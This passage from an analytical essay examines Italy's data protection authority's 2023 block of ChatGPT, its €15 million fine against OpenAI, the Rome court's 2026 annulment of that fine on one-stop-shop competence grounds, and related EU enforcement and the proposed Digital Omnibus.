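A rule about timing might explain Dans's positions on chatbots and social networks, but only if it exempted new products from existing law for a period, which he does not propose. At the end of the conversation with Hidalgo, he said that regulation was necessary but should probably come later and be "more about sorting out problems". Social networks are two decades old and their harms are well known, while ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy acted. But the Garante was applying an old law, the GDPR, to a new product, and Dans praises the GDPR even though it sets conditions that companies must meet before anyone comes to harm.

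He also distinguishes between a technology and what companies do with it. In February 2026 he wanted to outlaw a business model, and in April he warned against confusing a tool with its misuse. That distinction explains why he can attack Facebook without attacking the internet. It doesn't explain everything on his list, because he includes X for the way it slants content and says that spying is not the reason. It also does little to support his position on Italy, because the Garante objected to OpenAI's practices, not to chatbots as such.

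A ban on social networks for the whole population conflicts more directly with what he wrote in January 2025, when he called prohibition a blunt instrument that people usually misuse and gave social networks as an example. Part of the conflict is easy to reconcile, because he was writing about young people and education, and a year later he still opposed banning children from the networks. But banning everyone would still be a very blunt use of prohibition.

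An economic explanation fits most of the cases. Dans resists rules that keep a tool from people who could work better with it. He never describes Instagram as such a tool, and he thinks that removing the American networks would help European ones grow. With social networks, then, he doesn't have to choose between privacy and competitiveness. ChatGPT in March 2023 was a harder case, because it was useful at work and, in the Garante's view, unlawfully trained. He doesn't say in any of these later columns what a regulator should do when a product is both.

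## The case for the data protection authorities, and how their ChatGPT inquiries ended

The defence of the Garante starts from the fact that the GDPR already applied when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On this view, OpenAI launched without meeting duties that bound it from the first day. Two law scholars, Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, defended the authorities on these lines and added that popularity earns a product no exemption. (Aloisi teaches at IE University, like Dans.)

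The point about popularity is a fairly direct answer to Dans, whose worry depends on so many people finding ChatGPT useful. If companies got more time to comply because their products were useful, the law would be weakest against the products that reach the most people, and a competitor that spent six months on compliance before launch would just lose six months.

OpenAI said it released ChatGPT as a research preview to collect feedback and didn't expect it to become so popular, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome. That may well be true of November 2022, but it is hard to call ChatGPT a research preview after OpenAI began selling subscriptions on 1 February 2023, two months before the Garante acted.

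Even some sceptics of the later fine accept most of this. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an essay published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, questions the size of the fine but calls the underlying findings difficult to contest. It also credits the block with changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and argues that OpenAI would have made none of them voluntarily. This is convincing for the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age check, which OpenAI introduced within weeks of receiving the Garante's conditions. It is less convincing for OpenAI's European presence, which the essay attributes partly to pressure from the authorities, because OpenAI had registered its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order.

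### One law, many enforcers

Oreste Pollicino and Giovanni De Gregorio, two Italian law scholars, took a middle position. They asked whether the block was proportionate and whether national authorities should coordinate instead of acting one by one. Someone could share these concerns and still think that OpenAI broke the law.

The economist Judith Arnal makes a related argument in *AI at Risk in the EU*, which compares Meta's AI training in Britain and the EU. She blames Europe's trouble with AI on how authorities enforce the GDPR, not on the GDPR itself. Meta paused its plan in both places in June 2024. It announced that September that it would go ahead in Britain, but didn't start in the EU until May 2025.

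Spring 2023 fits her argument too, since Italy stopped OpenAI's processing while Spain only opened an inquiry. But the law and its enforcement are harder to separate than she suggests. Britain has one data protection authority, while the GDPR deliberately gives every EU country its own, so some divergence comes from the law itself. The extra months also had some value, since Meta came back with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and filters on what the model could output, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

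### From the taskforce to the fine

The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce published a report in May 2024, more than a year after the taskforce began. It drew up a common list of questions for OpenAI and found several of the company's practices problematic, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. The taskforce warned that OpenAI couldn't justify a failure to comply by claiming that compliance was technically impossible. But its views were only preliminary, because the national inquiries were still open.

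On 15 February 2024 Ireland's authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the EU. This complicated the inquiries, because the one-stop-shop rule now applied to OpenAI, with the DPC as lead authority. The taskforce acknowledged in a footnote to its report that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements to the DPC.

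The Garante had opened formal proceedings on 26 January, just 20 days before the recognition, and it carried on. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December, it fined OpenAI €15 million. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma lists five findings:

- OpenAI didn't notify the Garante of the data leak of 20 March 2023 (Article 33).
- It couldn't show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started (Articles 5 and 6).
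- Its privacy policy told people too little (Articles 5, 12 and 13).
- It had no system to verify users' ages (Articles 24 and 25).
- It never ran the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante now treated the leak as a separate offence and no longer listed the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people. It sent Ireland the part of the case it considered ongoing, which presumably included accuracy.

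The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet to teach people how to object to the use of their data for training. It took OpenAI's cooperative attitude into account when setting the fine, according to its press release (Garante, 2024).

Three days before the announcement, the EDPB had adopted an opinion on AI models at Ireland's request. The board confirmed that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training if, among other conditions, the company needs the data. It also warned that training a model unlawfully can make its later use unlawful.

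This was the first EU-wide guidance on the question, and it came two years after ChatGPT's launch, which somewhat weakens the claim that the law was already there for OpenAI to follow. In 2022 it was clear that a company needed some legal basis and had to tell people about the processing, but much less clear which basis would be valid for a model trained on text from the web. The Garante's finding on training concerned the clear requirement to have a basis, and faulted OpenAI for not having settled on one in advance. That is a much narrower complaint than saying no lawful basis existed.

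### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 a single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on the first ground, which was that the Garante no longer had competence, meaning the legal power to decide the case. Her reasoning went like this:

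1. The one-stop-shop rule, in Article 56 of the GDPR, decides which authority leads on cross-border processing.
2. OpenAI had no recognised establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante therefore acted lawfully when it opened its case in January.
3. The GDPR doesn't say what happens if an establishment appears in the middle of a case. The judge took the answer from a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The opinion isn't binding, but she treated it as authoritative guidance.
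4. The Garante reached its final decision more than eight months after Ireland took over as lead. It should have handed over the case in February.
5. No exception applied. A national authority can still handle a case that concerns only its own country, take urgent provisional measures under Article 66, or act if the lead authority declines the case.

In answer to the fourth step, the Garante argued that the one-stop-shop covers only continuing infringements, and that those in its decision had ended before February 2024. The clearest example is the failure to report the leak, since the deadline passed 72 hours after OpenAI learned of the leak. The Garante pointed out that the 2019 opinion described its subject as continuing infringements.

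The judge replied that the opinion uses the word "mainly", which does not exclude finished infringements. She also thought the Garante's test would work badly. A court would have to examine the infringements in detail before it could tell which authority had the power to examine them, and a case with several infringements could be split between two countries, as this one had been. She noted that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

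Having decided this, she didn't rule on the other nine grounds, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, whether the GDPR applied to it from launch day, or whether the fine was too high. She left each side to pay its own costs because the question was new.

### Infringements that nobody may be able to punish

In *Establish, Then Escape*, published in June 2026, Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga object to the ruling. They argue that which authority can act should depend on whether the infringement is over or still going on. An authority leads because a company is established in its country. Ireland had no such connection to OpenAI when the company failed to report the leak, and Christakis and Monga doubt that it can acquire one afterwards. If they are right, the ruling prevents Italy from acting but Ireland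 cannot act either, so no authority can punish OpenAI for what it did during the launch.

They illustrate the danger with DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek had an EU establishment recognised a month before the first fine, every pending case would fall under the Rome court's reasoning.

I find this persuasive for the leak, which has a definite deadline, but less so for the rest of the decision. An authority can describe training without a legal basis either as a completed failure to choose one in advance or as a violation that continues as long as the training does. The Garante's test would let an authority keep a case by choosing the description that suits it, and the judge was right to worry about that. But a more predictable rule is not much use if it leaves no authority in charge of the case.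 Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) goes further and describes the ruling as a playbook for foreign companies, which could launch without an establishment and then open one in a convenient country before being fined. A company could try this, but the judge did not find that OpenAI had, and OpenAI had registered its Irish company before the Garante issued any order. A company that tried it would also still be exposed to temporary measures in the meantime, as OpenAI was in 2023.

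The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. In June 2026 PPC Land still described an appeal as possible, and none seems to have been reported by early December. The Garante's *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), summarised for the press in July, doesn't mention the ruling, though it covers the year before the ruling.

### What the ruling means for the charge of overreach

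People who accuse the Garante of overreach may mean that it exceeded its legal powers, that it acted disproportionately, or that it harmed innovation. The ruling supports only the claim about legal powers, and only as it applies to the fine.

It doesn't extend to the 2023 block. The judge wasn't reviewing that order, but by her reasoning any national authority could act against OpenAI before the company had a recognised establishment. Even if there had been a lead authority, the GDPR would have let the Garante take urgent provisional measures.

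Whether the fine was proportionate remains open. OpenAI said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned, but that revenue is a poor yardstick, because most Italians used ChatGPT for free and the GDPR ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover. The Cross-Border Data Forum essay offers a better comparison, with the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. OpenAI's fine was three-quarters of that amount, and it is hard to see its conduct as three-quarters as bad.

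A court can annul a fine for reasons like these. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, though the court largely upheld the findings of infringement. The Rome judge did not reach these issues.

It wasn't for her to decide whether the Garante harmed innovation. The studies of Italian programmers and analysts are much better evidence on that.

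### The DeepSeek block

The Garante used its emergency power again in January 2025 against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, whose app had gained millions of downloads within days. The companies had told the Garante that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the restriction was still in force in March 2026.

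OpenAI and DeepSeek faced much the same measure, so the difference in how long the restrictions lasted probably has more to do with how the companies responded. OpenAI requested a meeting within days, and ChatGPT was back in four weeks. DeepSeek's case is closer to the long restriction Dans warned about, although Italian companies can still download its models and run them on their own machines.

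In 2025 the Garante also restricted Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people, and urgently banned an Amazon logistics company from processing data about more than 1,800 warehouse workers, including data on their health and union activity. These cases count against the idea that the Garante singles out chatbots or new technology, though critics can read them as evidence that it uses emergency measures too readily.

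### Spain's and Ireland's inquiries

No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. Spain's AEPD had announced its inquiry in April 2023. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, still listed the inquiry as under deliberation in *Spanish Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI ChatGPT's data processing practices*. In *R CTBG 2024-0872* (2024), a case before the Consejo de Transparencia, Spain's freedom-of-information body, an applicant complained that after a year the AEPD would offer only evasive generalities about the inquiry.

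The inquiry may have ended up in Dublin. The AEPD explains in one of its resolutions that, under Spanish law, it forwards a complaint to the lead authority when that authority is in another country, and provisionally closes its own file. The Rome judgment doesn't name the authorities that transferred their OpenAI cases, so it doesn't show whether Spain's was among them.

The AEPD also has little capacity to spare. Complaints rose by 64% in 2025 to the highest number in its history, according to its *Memoria anual 2025*, while its staff hardly grew. It resolved 76 complaints for every 100 it received, down from 96 the year before. Dans seems right to have called, in February 2026, for Spain to give the authority real resources.

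Ireland's regulator, the DPC, has been slow to handle complaints about ChatGPT. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT made false statements about people, which had been one of Italy's original grounds for its block. Austria's authority decided that the case was not its alone to decide, and the complaint reached an Irish complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year. The DPC has closed at least one other complaint, from the Netherlands, which the complainant withdrew as part of a settlement (DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026)).

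The DPC has been quicker when it could stop a company before or during training. Besides securing Meta's pause, it went to the Irish High Court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Within weeks, X agreed to stop permanently. As in Italy in 2023, early pressure changed what the company did without a years-long wait for a fine.

### The EU considers changing the law

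In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One new article would state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. National governments resisted at first, and their April 2026 draft still rejected the article, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

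Six months later, on 21 October, the Council, which represents the governments, announced a common position that brings back a version of the article (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) sets out the main terms. Companies could develop and run AI models on the basis of legitimate interest, and people would keep their right to object. Sensitive data, such as health records, could be in the training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

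None of this is law yet. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

The main dispute is over how much protection would remain. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data. noyb reads the text as presuming that a company's interest always wins. Cornelißen thinks the company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because that weighing is part of legitimate interest under Article 6. Cornelißen's reading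 seems closer to the terms of the article, but noyb may be right about how companies would use it. (noyb also writes that Germany supported the text. Rudl reports that it voted against, along with Austria and Estonia, though its reported objections were mostly about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.)

White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Irish minister who presented the position said it would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. That is close to Dans's argument, but the change would have only partly helped OpenAI in 2023. Legitimate interest would have been a safer legal basis for training, and OpenAI might not have had to report the leak, since the Council wants companies to notify authorities only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. But OpenAI would still have had to choose its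 legal basis before training and tell people what it was doing with their data.
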